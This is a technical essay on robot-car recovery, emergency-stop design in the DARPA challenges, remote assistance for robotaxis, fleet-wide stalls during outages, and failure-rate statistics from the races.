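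Waiting longer doesn't reverse this result. A long wait can show that a vehicle has broken down or that a queue isn't moving, but a concrete block looks the same after ten minutes as after one. Repeated readings don't help either when they share a cause, as with Boss's stale list. A miscalibrated lidar caused a similar problem when Boss reached a paved road from a bumpy dirt one. It briefly registered the sloping ground as obstacles, which moved each time the car did.

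Size is also a poor guide to which detections a car can ignore. Cornell's order made sense on a course without pedestrians, because small detections are more often noise and hitting a small object usually does less damage to the car. In a city, the same order would have the car ignore a small child before a parked van. It would be better to first ignore the detections with the least evidence, such as those from a single sensor that another sensor with a clear view of the spot doesn't confirm.

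Each relaxation exposes different people or objects to danger, so each needs its own evidence:

| Relaxation | Evidence to require first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the obstacle map | The sensors can observe all the cleared ground again before the car moves | Someone is in a blind spot |
| Reverse | Working rear sensors show free space for the whole distance | A vehicle pulls up behind |
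| Use the oncoming lane | A clear view for the whole manoeuvre, and a gap to return to | A car turns in from a side street |
| Leave the road | Sensors have measured the ground and found no people on it | Soft ground or a drop that the sensors missed |
| Ignore a detected obstacle | A different type of sensor, or a person, identifies it as harmless | Both make the same mistake |

Designers can calculate how far a car must be able to see before it enters the oncoming lane. If it has to cover 40 metres on the wrong side at 5 m/s, it will be there for eight seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph travels 107 metres in that time, so the lane must be clear for about 147 metres. Talos's lidar detected obstacles reliably only to about 30 metres, and its radars had to cover the rest. Even 147 metres of empty road would not have ruled out Skynet's encounter, because XAV-250 came from round a corner. Close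 to an intersection, the car also needs a view into the side streets, or it should stay in the queue.

A stopped car is hardest to get moving again when the obstacle it has recorded is in a blind spot, where its sensors can't check whether the obstacle is still there. During a U-turn in qualifying, Boss got two wheels onto a kerb, and as it backed off it stirred up dust that its software recorded as an obstacle. The dust settled, but the obstacle stayed on record because it was at the edge of the blind spot round the car, where the software never deleted anything. An overhead branch made the way back look blocked too. Boss shuffled for about a minute before it had moved far enough to observe the spot again. The team then changed the software to treat obstacles in the blind spot like any others.

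That change solved the problem with the dust, but there was a good reason for the old rule. When the sensors lose an object beside the car, their data can't show whether it has gone or is only hidden, as the Cruise crash later showed with a person. A safer compromise would be to keep the record of anything that might be a person until a sensor has observed that the ground is empty, and let other records expire. If the car has no sensor covering that ground, someone needs to look. Boss's software made a random move when it had no better option left. That was a sensible last resort on a closed course, but on a street the car would also need clear ground on every side first.

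### When the car should ask for help

Boss had to recover from failures without human help. The team later concluded that enabling it to recover from so many kinds of failure had made the software much more complex, and that the recoveries were still slow. The team estimated that Boss might have requested help from a person three times during the final, and that this help would have saved about 15 minutes.

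The 15-minute figure is plausible. If the three occasions were the three long recoveries, those together took more than five and a half minutes, and 2 miles of detours at Boss's average speed of 14 mph took almost nine more. But 15 minutes is only five minutes per request, so if the estimate assumes an immediate answer, a helper who took five minutes each time would have saved no time.

How often a car requests help depends on how soon it gives up. Boss would have needed someone about every 15 minutes if it had asked at every failure, but once every 83 minutes if it had tried only the first level of recovery before asking. Urmson and colleagues warned in 2008 that a car that asks too often loses the benefit of driving itself. Safety is another reason to leave the first level to the car, because it stays in its lane or intersection and still avoids every obstacle.

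Robotaxi companies now roughly divide the work between the car and remote staff. Waymo says its cars can send remote staff a question when a scene is unclear. Staff can answer it or suggest a path, but the car's software keeps control of the driving and can reject the suggestion. A person can often recognise a plastic bag or a broken-down lorry at a glance, which gives the car evidence it would otherwise lack for ignoring an obstacle or crossing a centre line. The car's sensors are better at detecting whether another vehicle is approaching at that moment, so the car should move only when the person's judgement and the sensor data agree. However, remote staff can't inspect a blind spot that no camera covers.

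## Stopping and helping a car from outside

People outside a robot car can stop it or guide it. In the DARPA races, officials followed each robot in another vehicle and could stop any robot by radio. Today's robotaxi companies employ remote staff who each look after dozens of cars.

### Run, pause and disable

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* gave the emergency stop two modes, a normal one and a disabling one. Caltech's engineers called the normal mode "pause", so a car was always in one of three states:

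| State | Engine and computers | Braking | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | On | The car's software brakes as needed | An official sends a stop signal |
| Pause | On | The software stops the car promptly | An official lifts the signal and the car drives on |
| Disable | Engine off, along with whatever else must be off to keep the car still | The car must stop promptly even if a pause has failed | The team has to recover the car |

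DARPA lent each team a radio receiver with two on/off outputs, one to pause the car and one to disable it. The pause output could switch on and off repeatedly, but the disable output was meant to latch so that nobody could undo it by radio.

A pause depends on the car's own software, so it had no effect on Golem 2 after the car's control program crashed. In *CajunBot*, Lakhotia, Maida and colleagues describe how the receiver on the University of Louisiana's six-wheeler passed a pause to the software, which slowed the vehicle at the highest deceleration it considered safe. A disable signal bypassed the computers, and a separate control box cut the throttle, killed the engine and pulled both brake levers. The team warned that such an abrupt halt could cause damage at high speed, so during testing it was sometimes better for an operator to take over the driving by remote control.

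DARPA also required stop buttons on the outside of every vehicle, with instructions in English and Spanish. A person standing anywhere around the vehicle had to be able to reach one, even when the vehicle was moving at walking pace. A flashing amber light and an intermittent siren had to run whenever the vehicle was free to move, including when it had stopped by itself to work out a path. Both had to turn off once an emergency stop had brought the vehicle to a halt, then run for at least five seconds before it moved again, so anyone approaching a stationary vehicle could tell whether it might drive off.

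### Brakes that work without power

Cutting the power to a car with electrically operated brakes can leave it rolling. The teams solved this in different ways.

Caltech's van Alice had four brake pistons, each about twice as strong as the next smallest. If their strengths are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the software can produce any whole-number force from 0 to 15 by choosing which ones to fire. Murray and colleagues also planned a fifth cylinder, separate from these four, that would fire if the van lost power. They wrote in August 2005 that it "will be set-up", so their paper describes a design and not a test.

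Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes a simpler arrangement on Bob, the team's 2004 vehicle. A gas spring beside the electric brake actuator pushed in the braking direction. The actuator controlled the pedal while the power was on, and without power the spring alone pressed hard enough to stop the vehicle quickly.

In Team Overbot's fail-safe brake, the relay between the battery and the brake motor needed current to stay in its driving position, so any loss of that current applied the brakes. Nagle (2003), in *Emergency stop system*, checked the design for single points of failure. A failed relay coil would apply the brakes, but braking still depended on the relay, the brake motor, a pressure switch and a circuit breaker, none of which had a backup. The throttle dropped to idle through a separate connection, which gave some protection if the brakes failed.

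Overbot's brake also needed a charged battery. A gas spring needs no electricity, so it works in more kinds of failure, but with one, a loose connector that briefly interrupts the power will stop the car hard, wherever it is.

### What a lost radio link should mean

A car that can no longer receive a stop signal can either drive on, with nobody able to stop it, or halt for what may be only a few seconds of bad reception. The emergency-stop section of the April 2003 rules doesn't specify which, and wording elsewhere in the rules supports both readings. One clause has a paused car resume when the stop signal goes away, which suggests that silence meant "drive". But DARPA planned to start the race by establishing radio links to all the vehicles, and it gave a car ten minutes to show that it could move after its link came back, which suggests that a car could drive only while it was receiving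 a signal.

The answer was probably in a later document. Team Overbot's list of its correspondence with DARPA includes an emergency-stop manual from November 2003 and updated rules from January 2004.

As a precaution, the control box for CajunBot's own remote control disabled the vehicle if it went out of range, unless the team had switched that function off. This rule is sound on a test field, but it would be a nuisance on a desert course, because a car that lost the signal in a canyon would stop there and remain out of range.

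The delay before such a rule takes effect also matters. At 25 mph, a car travels 11 metres for every second the software waits before treating the link as lost. A one-second wait would make the car stop at every brief fade in the signal, while a ten-second wait would let it travel more than 100 metres out of anyone's control.

A transmitter that follows the car largely avoids the dilemma, since it is rarely far away or behind a hill.

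### The chase vehicle

At first DARPA expected each team to supply the vehicle that would follow its robot car. Under an earlier version of DARPA's *Rules*, a judge from the agency was to ride in this "safety vehicle". By April 2003 DARPA had taken over both the following vehicles and the emergency stop. Volunteers, including two engineers who later co-wrote the Ford team's paper with McBride and colleagues, did some of the work.

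In 2007 the driver of the chase vehicle supervised the robot and could pause it or, in extreme cases, disable it. Safety officials also stood around the course, and a command centre tracked every vehicle and could stop all the robots at once. Stopping robots from outside prevented some damage. DARPA reports that TerraMax went wrong in a parking lot and that officials stopped it moments before it entered the base's old commissary building.

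The officials' stops also affected what the races tested. Jim Crittenden, who led Team Mojavaton, told Automation Notebook's *Team Mojavaton Tackles DARPA's Latest Urban Challenge* (2007) that when his vehicle caught up with another one in 2005, DARPA paused the slower vehicle, so the faster one only had to pass a stationary obstacle. CajunBot's team was proud of passing two vehicles that were still in the race, but if officials followed the same practice, both were standing still. The 2005 results therefore contain almost no evidence on how the cars would have coped with moving traffic.

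Pauses also complicated the timing. Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005) gave the first finishing times from DARPA's website, which put Sandstorm two minutes ahead of Stanley. Those times included the pauses, and Stanley was the winner once officials subtracted them.

### What a pause can do to the car

Digital Auto Drive's vehicle had been doing well in 2004 until it got stuck on a football-sized rock after its pause. Only two vehicles went further that day.

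The vehicle used only cameras, and Nagle suspected that it got stuck because it measured distance by comparing images taken as it moved. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the edge of a rock 10 metres ahead and half a metre to one side appears 40 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car has driven 1 metre, the edge appears 44 pixels from the centre, and software can work out the distance from the difference. When the car is parked there is no difference, so the software has no distances to use when the car sets off again.

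Nagle only suspected this, and there is some reason to doubt it. DARPA's technical evaluators praised one 2004 entry for custom hardware that ran a stereo algorithm in real time. They didn't name the team, but if they meant this one, and "stereo" meant two cameras side by side, as it usually does, the vehicle could have measured distances while stopped.

The pause may also have mattered because it took away the vehicle's momentum. A vehicle rolling at 10 mph has enough kinetic energy to lift itself by a metre, so it may bounce over a rock that is 17 cm high. If it starts from rest with a wheel against the same rock, it has to climb on engine force alone. DARPA's short account fits either explanation, as well as the possibility that the rock was too close to the bumper for the cameras to cover.

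The cause of CajunBot's failure is much more certain. In 2005 officials paused it at about mile 17 for about 45 minutes so that Stanley, Sandstorm and H1ghlander could go through first. CajunBot's brake motors turned screws that stay locked without current, so a long pause should have been harmless. But the team had replaced the transmission in under seven hours during the qualifying event and had not calibrated the motors correctly afterwards. The levers could not physically reach the position the software treated as "fully braked", so the motors kept pushing towards it at full current until they burned out. Lakhotia and colleagues write that officials disabled the vehicle after 20 minutes of attempts to restart it.

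The vehicle might have driven many more miles with this calibration error if nobody had asked it to wait.

### Ben and Knight Rider

Pausing one car also affects others. In the near miss of 2007, Knight Rider had merged in front of Ben, and there wasn't enough room for Knight Rider's chase vehicle to follow, so it ended up behind Ben. To reunite Knight Rider with its chase vehicle, officials paused Knight Rider in the lane that Ben was entering, and then had to pause Ben too.

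They expected Ben to stay in the left lane and go past. But Fletcher and colleagues explain that the course required every robot on that road to move from the left lane to the right before the turn at the end, so Ben had to make the same lane change as Knight Rider.

The officials knew the course and could see both cars, but they could not see Ben's planned path, which existed only in its computers. A human driver would at least have signalled a lane change to anyone watching.

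In hindsight, officials should have paused Ben first. Knight Rider could then have stopped anywhere ahead of it without risk. Officials had paid attention to the order in the earlier encounter between Skynet and XAV-250, when they paused both, released XAV-250 so that it could clear the road, and only then released Skynet.

The ability to stop a car from outside was still worth having. No robot seriously damaged another in any of the races, and TerraMax would otherwise have hit a wall. But an official who presses the button decides where the car stops, usually with a poorer view than the car's sensors have and without knowing what nearby cars are about to do.

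### How remote staff help a robotaxi

DARPA had at least one person watching each robot. A commercial service could not pay for that, so robotaxi companies wait for the car to send a request for help. A typical question is whether a row of traffic cones closes a lane or marks the way through roadworks.

Remote staff generally answer questions instead of steering, partly because of delay. If the video and the reply together take 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 mph moves 4 metres before a steering command reaches it. A dropped connection would also leave a remotely steered car with no driver. An answer such as "the left lane is open" stays true for longer than 0.3 seconds, and the car's own software handles whatever happens in the meantime.

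A small staff can support a large fleet because most cars need no help most of the time. In November 2023, Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

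If cars receive help 3% of the time, a fleet of 800 would have 24 cars receiving help at an average moment. Forty assistants would be busy 60% of the time, which leaves comfortable spare capacity as long as the cars need help independently of one another.

### When many cars stop together

The main public cases of fleet-wide stalls all had a cause that reached many cars at once:

| Date | Company and city | Cars | Stated cause |
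|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | Cruise, San Francisco | Nearly 60 over 90 minutes | Lost contact with a company server |
| 11 August 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco | About 10 | Overloaded mobile network |
| 20 December 2025 | Waymo, San Francisco | No figure in the company's account | Backlog of questions about unlit traffic lights |
| 31 March 2026 | Baidu, Wuhan | About 100 or more | "System malfunction", according to the police |

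WIRED reported the June 2022 figures from internal Cruise messages. As many as 20 cars jammed one part of the city, some on pedestrian crossings. The same outage kept remote staff from moving the cars, so employees had to collect them in person. WIRED also reported that Cruise had lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes on 18 May. Messages that a company's own staff write during a failure are good evidence because they aren't written for the public.

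In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled and blocked streets in the North Beach district for around 15 minutes. The day before, California's utilities regulator had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network. The festival was several miles away in Golden Gate Park, so if Cruise was right, the congestion must have spread well beyond the crowd or hit cars near the park first. Cruise didn't specify which in its statement.

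A power outage on Saturday 20 December 2025, caused partly by a substation fire, affected about 130,000 customers at its peak and put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treated an unlit signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but in some cases it first sent a person a request for confirmation. Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and some cars had waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company suspended its service on the Saturday evening.

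The 7,000 crossings show that the software could handle a dark junction, but Waymo didn't publish the number of long waits with that figure, so we can't tell from it how often the software failed to cross in a reasonable time.

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them on fast elevated roads with passengers inside. The city's police said the preliminary cause was a system malfunction and reported no injuries. That could mean a failed server, a bad software update or a lost network connection, and each would need a different repair.

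In both Cruise cases, losing contact with the company was enough to stop a car. CajunBot's remote control followed the same rule. The rule makes sense for one vehicle, since a car that can't call for help should perhaps not keep driving. But all the cars share the network and the servers, so one failure can stop many of them at once.

### A queue of 800 cars

Suppose a power cut makes 800 cars send a question at the same moment, and 40 people are on duty, each needing one minute per answer. Each person has 20 cars to answer, so the last cars wait 20 minutes and the average car about ten and a half. If all 70 of Waymo's assistants worked on that one city, the longest wait would be about 11 minutes. Sharing staff between cities therefore shortens the wait, but not when the cause is a faulty server that affects every city.

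A car that gets an answer from an assistant soon rejoins the queue, because the next traffic light is dark too. Suppose each car drives for two minutes before it reaches another unlit junction and needs help again. The 40 assistants release 40 cars a minute, so only 80 cars are moving at any time. The other 720 are waiting at junctions, and this continues until the power comes back.

The same arithmetic shows what different remedies would achieve:

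| Change | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 720 |
| Twice as many staff | 80 | 160 | 640 |
| Answers in 15 seconds | 160 | 320 | 480 |
| Questions at only one junction in ten | About 38 | About 760 | About 40 |

In the last row, each car drives for an average of 20 minutes between questions, so the fleet produces slightly fewer questions than the staff can answer. Questions that arrive in bunches would make the real figure somewhat worse. Reducing the number of questions still helps far more than hiring, and it also works late at night, when few people are on duty.

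The numbers are invented, and the real outage was milder because Waymo's cars requested help only some of the time. But the jump from the first row to the last shows how a fleet can run well for years and then get stuck. The queue stays short while requests are below the staff's capacity, but it grows every minute once they rise even modestly above it.

### Why a rule that is safe for one car can block a city

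Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is a good rule for a single car. It delays the car by a minute, but it may prevent a crash if the software has misread the signal. Engineers who test the rule one car at a time will find only benefits.

The disruption a stopped car causes depends on how many other cars are following it. If a city lane normally carries ten vehicles a minute, a car that blocks it for 20 minutes holds up 200 vehicles. At 7 metres per vehicle, that queue would be 1.4 km long. Many drivers will turn off before it gets that long, but where streets cross every 150 metres or so, the queue soon blocks side streets too. Robotaxis further back then can't reach the kerb, and neither can a repair van.

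Independent failures almost never leave many cars stuck at once. If each of 800 cars is stuck for one minute in a thousand, fewer than one is stuck on average, and the chance of finding 20 stuck at once is negligible. A power cut, a network fault or a software update makes the failures coincide, much as a shared USB hub made RASCAL's spare sensors fail together.

Where a car stops also matters. Any of these stops may meet the standards' definition of a minimal risk condition, because the definition covers only the vehicle and not the street around it. MIT's 2007 rule for Talos let the car enter a restricted area only if it could stop on the far side. It would help if designers applied the same rule to requests for help, so a car that may need to ask should do so from a place where it can wait without blocking others.

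### What fire crews complained of

San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told regulators in August 2023 that her department had recorded 55 incidents with robotaxis that year. Cars had stopped in front of fire engines, entered fire scenes and come close to hoses. Crews especially disliked having to assign someone to watch a car that might move at any time.

In one case that January, firefighters could not keep a Cruise car away from their hoses until they broke its front window. DARPA's vehicles in 2004 would have had a labelled stop button on the outside and a light to show whether the car was free to move. Robotaxis understandably don't have a public stop button, because people could misuse it. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised many robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a button would have made this even easier.

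The companies instead give emergency crews a telephone number and written instructions. Crews can talk to remote staff, who may move the car or release its controls so that an officer can drive it. This works well for one car on an ordinary night, but when a whole fleet stalls, the same staff are busy with hundreds of cars and the crew may have to wait in the queue.

### Remedies and new rules

After the December power cut, Waymo said that it had required the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It announced that it would give its software information about regional outages, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is the remedy in the last row of the table. It should help because one car that finds a traffic light dark can't easily rule out a dirty camera or a lorry in front of the signal. If 50 other cars also find their signals dark and the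 power company reports an outage, a camera fault is very unlikely, and this information largely answers the questions that the cars are all sending to staff.

The new rule removes a check. An outage map can be out of date, and if power has just returned to one junction, the car has to detect a working red light where the map still shows an outage. So the outage information should change only whether the car asks for help with a dark signal, not how the software reads a lit one.

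During the outage, Waymo also had cars pull over and park so it could bring them back to its depots in groups. Suspending the service keeps new passengers out of the cars but doesn't move the cars that are already stranded. Collecting those by hand is slow. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, 60 cars take three hours, and the crews have to drive through the traffic that those cars are holding up.

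A car that loses contact with the company but still has working sensors and a stored map can leave the traffic lane and park without help from a server, so it should drive to the nearest suitable kerb instead of stopping immediately. Designers can test this by cutting the connection to an entire simulated fleet, since disconnecting only one car would miss the competition for parking spaces.

Regulators have limited fleet size as a safeguard. After a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided in August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. A smaller fleet blocks fewer streets, but the limit doesn't fix what makes the cars stop together.

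Under a California law that took effect on 1 July 2026, companies must maintain a telephone line for emergency officials and fit their driverless cars with a device for two-way voice contact. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. Regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles completed in April 2026 also require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and to report cars that become immobilised.

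The 30-second limit in effect requires separate staff for emergency calls, because no company could meet it from a shared queue during an outage. The order to clear an area can keep cars away from a fire, but only if the cars can still receive messages and move. In June 2022 Cruise's cars lost contact with the server, so an order to leave would not have reached them.

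## Testing for rare failures and reading the race results

A robotaxi fleet can run for years before a power cut exposes a weakness in its software, and Golem 2 drove well for 22 miles before its program ran out of memory. To find such faults earlier, engineers need to know how often cars fail and which tests make rare faults appear. They can study 47 attempts from the DARPA races, 36 of which ended before the finish.

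### The 13 starters of 2004

DARPA counted 15 vehicles in the first race in its 2006 report to Congress, apparently including the two that withdrew. The official 2004 results and Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup* (2004) both give 13 starters. The distances and endings below come from the official results, and the last column is a judgement based on all the accounts.

| Team | Miles | How the run ended | Likely type of cause |
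|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Sandstorm) | 7.4 | Slipped off a hairpin bend | Software, uncertain |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Got stuck in an embankment | Unknown |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Got stuck on a rock after a pause | Sensing, uncertain |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Had too little throttle for a hill | Setup |
| Caltech | 1.3 | Left the course and went through a fence | Unknown |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | Kept backing away from bushes | Sensing |
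| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and stood still | Unknown |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | Ran into wire | Sensing |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over at its first 90-degree turn | Unknown |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | Brakes locked | Mechanics |
| Axion Racing | 0 | Circled the wrong way in the start area | Unknown |
| CajunBot | 0 | Brushed a wall | Unknown |
| Palos Verdes High School | 0 | Hit a wall | Unknown |

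More than half of the causes are unknown because DARPA usually recorded only the last thing that happened. ENSCO's vehicle may have flipped because someone had set too high a speed for the turn, because the steering overshot, or because the software had underestimated the speed. Each of these causes would need a different repair.

### Sandstorm's six incidents

Sandstorm shows how much a one-line result can leave out. DARPA reported that it veered off course and got caught on a berm, a bank of earth beside the track. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004), in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, reconstructed the run from the car's logs and found six incidents in 25 minutes:

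- Sandstorm hit three fence posts. The lidar detected all three, but the planner made the car swerve at the wrong point along its path. The team already knew about this weakness. The third post was reinforced, and the car pushed against it for almost two minutes before it gave way.
- It stopped for about five seconds, probably because interference had produced a false pause signal. The software had no command of its own for a temporary stop, and five seconds was the minimum length of a pause.
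- It hit a boulder that its sensors had detected. The route prepared before the start ran about a metre to the left of the road's centre, and the permitted corridor was only a metre wide there, so the software was not allowed to steer round the boulder.
- It slipped off the hairpin bend and got stuck on a buried rock.

The trouble at the hairpin started with a filter the team had written while the lidar's moving mount was still unreliable. The filter discarded any scan in which the road seemed to lie in an implausible direction. The prepared route had a sharp corner where the real road curved, so the filter discarded good scans and the car followed GPS alone.

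Three errors then pushed the car towards the inside of the bend. The GPS measurement of the route was inaccurate, the route's straight segments cut across the curve, and the path-following program tended to cut corners. Together they put Sandstorm 1.5 to 2 metres to the left of the road's centre. Urmson and colleagues judged that the three contributed about equally, so each accounts for roughly 50 to 67 cm.

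Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* gives a simpler explanation, that Sandstorm misjudged the bend by six inches (15 cm). If both figures are right, removing any one of the three errors would have kept the car on the road. Smoothing the route or keeping the lidar data would probably have worked too. Each of these faults could then be called the cause.

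The six-inch figure may not be reliable, though. According to the university's article, the outside tyres left the road, but the technical report describes the car slipping off on the inside. The article also quotes the team's leader as saying that Virginia Tech's vehicle went about half a mile, although it never left the start area.

GPS error could also reasonably be considered the cause, since Urmson and colleagues thought that Sandstorm would probably not have failed in any of the incidents without it. They did not call it the root cause, because the software should have been able to correct an error of that size. All the incidents happened close to power lines, and the team wanted to know whether the lines had affected the positioning unit.

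The logs also contained a fault that did no harm. The team had replaced the long-range lidar after a rollover in testing, and the replacement made 15 scans a second, while the filter was set up for 20, so the software discarded lidar data several times when the car accelerated. This happened on easy ground, but losing the data on a bend could have ended the car's race earlier.

### The outcomes of 2005 and 2007

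TerraMax was the only 2005 finisher to exceed the ten-hour limit, partly because it was slow. DARPA stopped it at sunset and let it continue the next morning. Its engine and driving system ran overnight while it stood still, which was a useful endurance test for its software.

| Team | Miles | How the run ended | Likely type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Red Team, Red Team Too, Gray Team | 132 | Finished within the limit | |
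| TerraMax | 132 | Finished the next day | |
| ENSCO | 81 | Burst a tyre off the course, after its frame bent | Mechanics |
| Axion Racing | 66 | Got stuck in sand, perhaps after a suspension failure | Mechanics, uncertain |
| Virginia Tech (Cliff) | 44 | Engine trouble | Mechanics |
| Virginia Tech (Rocky) | 39 | Generator shut down | Power |
| Desert Buckeyes | 29 | No clear account | Unknown |
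| Insight Racing | 26 | No clear account | Unknown |
| Digital Auto Drive | 26 | Vibration loosened a lidar wire | Sensing |
| Mojavaton | 23 | No clear account | Unknown |
| Golem Group | 22 | Program ran out of memory | Software |
| CajunBot | 17 | Brake motor burned out | Setup |
| SciAutonics/Auburn (RASCAL) | 16 | Lost lidar and position data | Sensing |
| CIMAR | 14 | Drove into a bush after GPS reported the wrong accuracy | Position |
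| Intelligent Vehicle Safety Technologies | 14 | Navigation error | Position, uncertain |
| Princeton | 10 | Old obstacles slowed the software | Software |
| Cornell | 9 | Hit a wall, probably after pitch errors | Position, uncertain |
| Caltech | 8 | Hit a barrier | Position |
| MonsterMoto | 7 | No clear account | Unknown |
| MITRE | 1 | Dust looked like obstacles | Sensing |

Rocky's generator, a cheap part, had a sensor that protected it by shutting it down when the oil was low. On a steep hill the oil sloshed to one side and the sensor stopped the generator. The computers lost power, and the whole vehicle stopped.

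In 2007 six of the 11 cars finished, three of them with some human help. The causes of the other five failures are all unclear:

| Car | How the run ended |
|---|---|
| AnnieWay | Stopped too long at the entrance to a traffic circle |
| XAV-250 | Stopped or drove too slowly at an intersection |
| TerraMax | Drove towards a building |
| Knight Rider | Pulled off the road into a carport |
| Caroline | DARPA retired it after its collision with Talos |

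MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reports AnnieWay's long stop. Oren (2007), in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, writes that TerraMax stood still for 20 minutes during a parking task before it suddenly accelerated and jumped a kerb. TerraMax's standstill and sudden acceleration could have come from one software fault or from two.

Eyewitness reports like Oren's are valuable but sometimes wrong about the order and cause of events. He heard that officials had removed XAV-250 before he watched the traffic jam around Knight Rider, but Fletcher and colleagues place XAV-250 in that jam. A Cornell team member told him that a bug in the throttle controller had stalled Skynet before it collided with Talos. The two teams' joint paper, which is stronger evidence, attributes the stall to false obstacles.

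Here are the 36 failures by their likely cause:

| Type of cause | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | Total | Of which uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Position | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Software | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mechanics and power | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Setup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unknown | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | |

Sensing and position problems account for half of the 20 failures with a likely cause. The 16 failures with unknown causes could easily change that share, and some failures fit two rows. RASCAL's suspected USB hub fault, for example, could also count as a power problem.

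All four cars that stopped after mile 30 in 2005 probably had mechanical or power trouble. DARPA's judgement that every car was mechanically capable of finishing therefore looks too generous. Most of the other cars dropped out too early to test their mechanical parts as thoroughly.

### Miles between failures

The 2004 cars covered 29.2 miles in total and had 13 race-ending failures, or one per 2.2 miles. Without the four cars that never left the start area, the figure is one per 3.2 miles.

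For 2005 there are two ways to estimate the average distance between failures, *m*. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of covering a distance *d* without a failure is

*P* = e^(−*d*/*m*)

Five of 23 cars finished the 132 miles, so *P* is 0.217 and *m* is about 86 miles. This estimate treats a car that stopped at mile 81 the same as one that stopped at mile 1. The better method under the same assumption is to divide the total miles driven by the number of failures, which gives 1,112 / 18, or about 62 miles.

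Splitting the course at mile 30 shows that the rate was not constant:

| Part of the course | Miles driven by all cars | Failures | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 miles | 492 | 14 | 35 |
| Mile 30 to the finish | 620 | 4 | 155 |

If the failure rate had been constant, about eight of the 18 failures would have fallen in the first 30 miles. The chance of 14 or more falling there would have been about one in 250, although that overstates the evidence a little because the split at mile 30 was chosen after the results were known.

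The failure rate can fall even if no car becomes more reliable. Suppose half the cars fail once every 20 miles on average and the other half once every 500. At the start, the field's failure rate is one per 38 miles. By mile 30, most of the less reliable cars have dropped out, and the rate among the remaining cars is one per 89 miles. Some faults also need time or distance to appear, as Golem 2's did, and others appear only at a particular place, such as a steep hill.

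Software progress was also only part of the reason for the jump from 2.2 to 62 miles between 2004 and 2005. The 2004 course reached the switchbacks of Daggett Ridge within about seven miles, while the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and had its hardest pass at the end. The teams had 19 more months to prepare, and DARPA chose the field more strictly. Every car it admitted in 2005 had finished at least one qualifying run. In 2004 it admitted 15 vehicles, although only eight had completed the qualifying course.

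Preparation also matters. Sandstorm covered 7.4 miles in the 2004 race and all 132 miles in 2005. The vehicle was much the same, but it had new software and another year of testing. In both races, people edited its route before the start.

A hardware fault can limit a car without anyone noticing the fault. H1ghlander, the Red Team's second car, lost engine power during the 2005 race and finished third. Twelve years later, team members found by accident that pressing on an electronic filter in the engine's wiring made the engine lose power. They suspected that a rollover before the race had damaged the filter.

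For 2007, the estimated distance between failures depends on what counts as a failure. Each car chose its own route between checkpoints, so course lengths varied, and Oren gives an average of 55 miles. With six finishers, the constant-rate formula gives 91 miles between failures. If needing human help counts as a failure, only three cars succeeded and the figure drops to 42 miles.

### What a short test can predict

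DARPA found that performance in the 2005 qualifying event correlated highly with performance in the race. This holds for the best cars in the published results, where five finished all four qualifying runs and four of those five finished the race.

Among cars that didn't finish all four qualifying runs, the number of runs finished predicted little about the race. The six cars that finished three runs averaged 19 miles in the race, while the 12 that finished only one or two averaged 34. Gray Team's car finished one qualifying run and came fourth in the race. The four runs totaled only about ten miles, too short to distinguish a car that fails every 20 miles from one that fails every 100.

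A qualifying run can also test software that isn't used in the race. For the 2004 qualifying course, the Red Team added a program that stopped Sandstorm for a moving obstacle. The team removed it before the race because it also misidentified gentle hills as obstacles. Sandstorm's good performance at the moving obstacle was therefore no evidence of how it would behave in the desert.

### The rule of three

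If a car's true failure rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So when a car drives *n* miles without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. They call this the rule of three.

For example, 300 miles without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below one per 100 miles. If the car fails once during the test, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the car would need about 470 miles to support the same claim.

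| Goal | Average miles between failures | Clean test miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of finishing the 2005 course | 190 | 570 |
| 95% chance of finishing it | 2,570 | 7,700 |
| No more deaths than with human drivers in the US, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles | 83 million | 250 million |

In its paper before the 2005 race, the Stanford team reported many hundreds of autonomous miles. Even with no failures, that distance would have supported only somewhat better than even odds of finishing. Driving the 7,700 miles in the second row would take 17 days non-stop at Stanley's winning speed.

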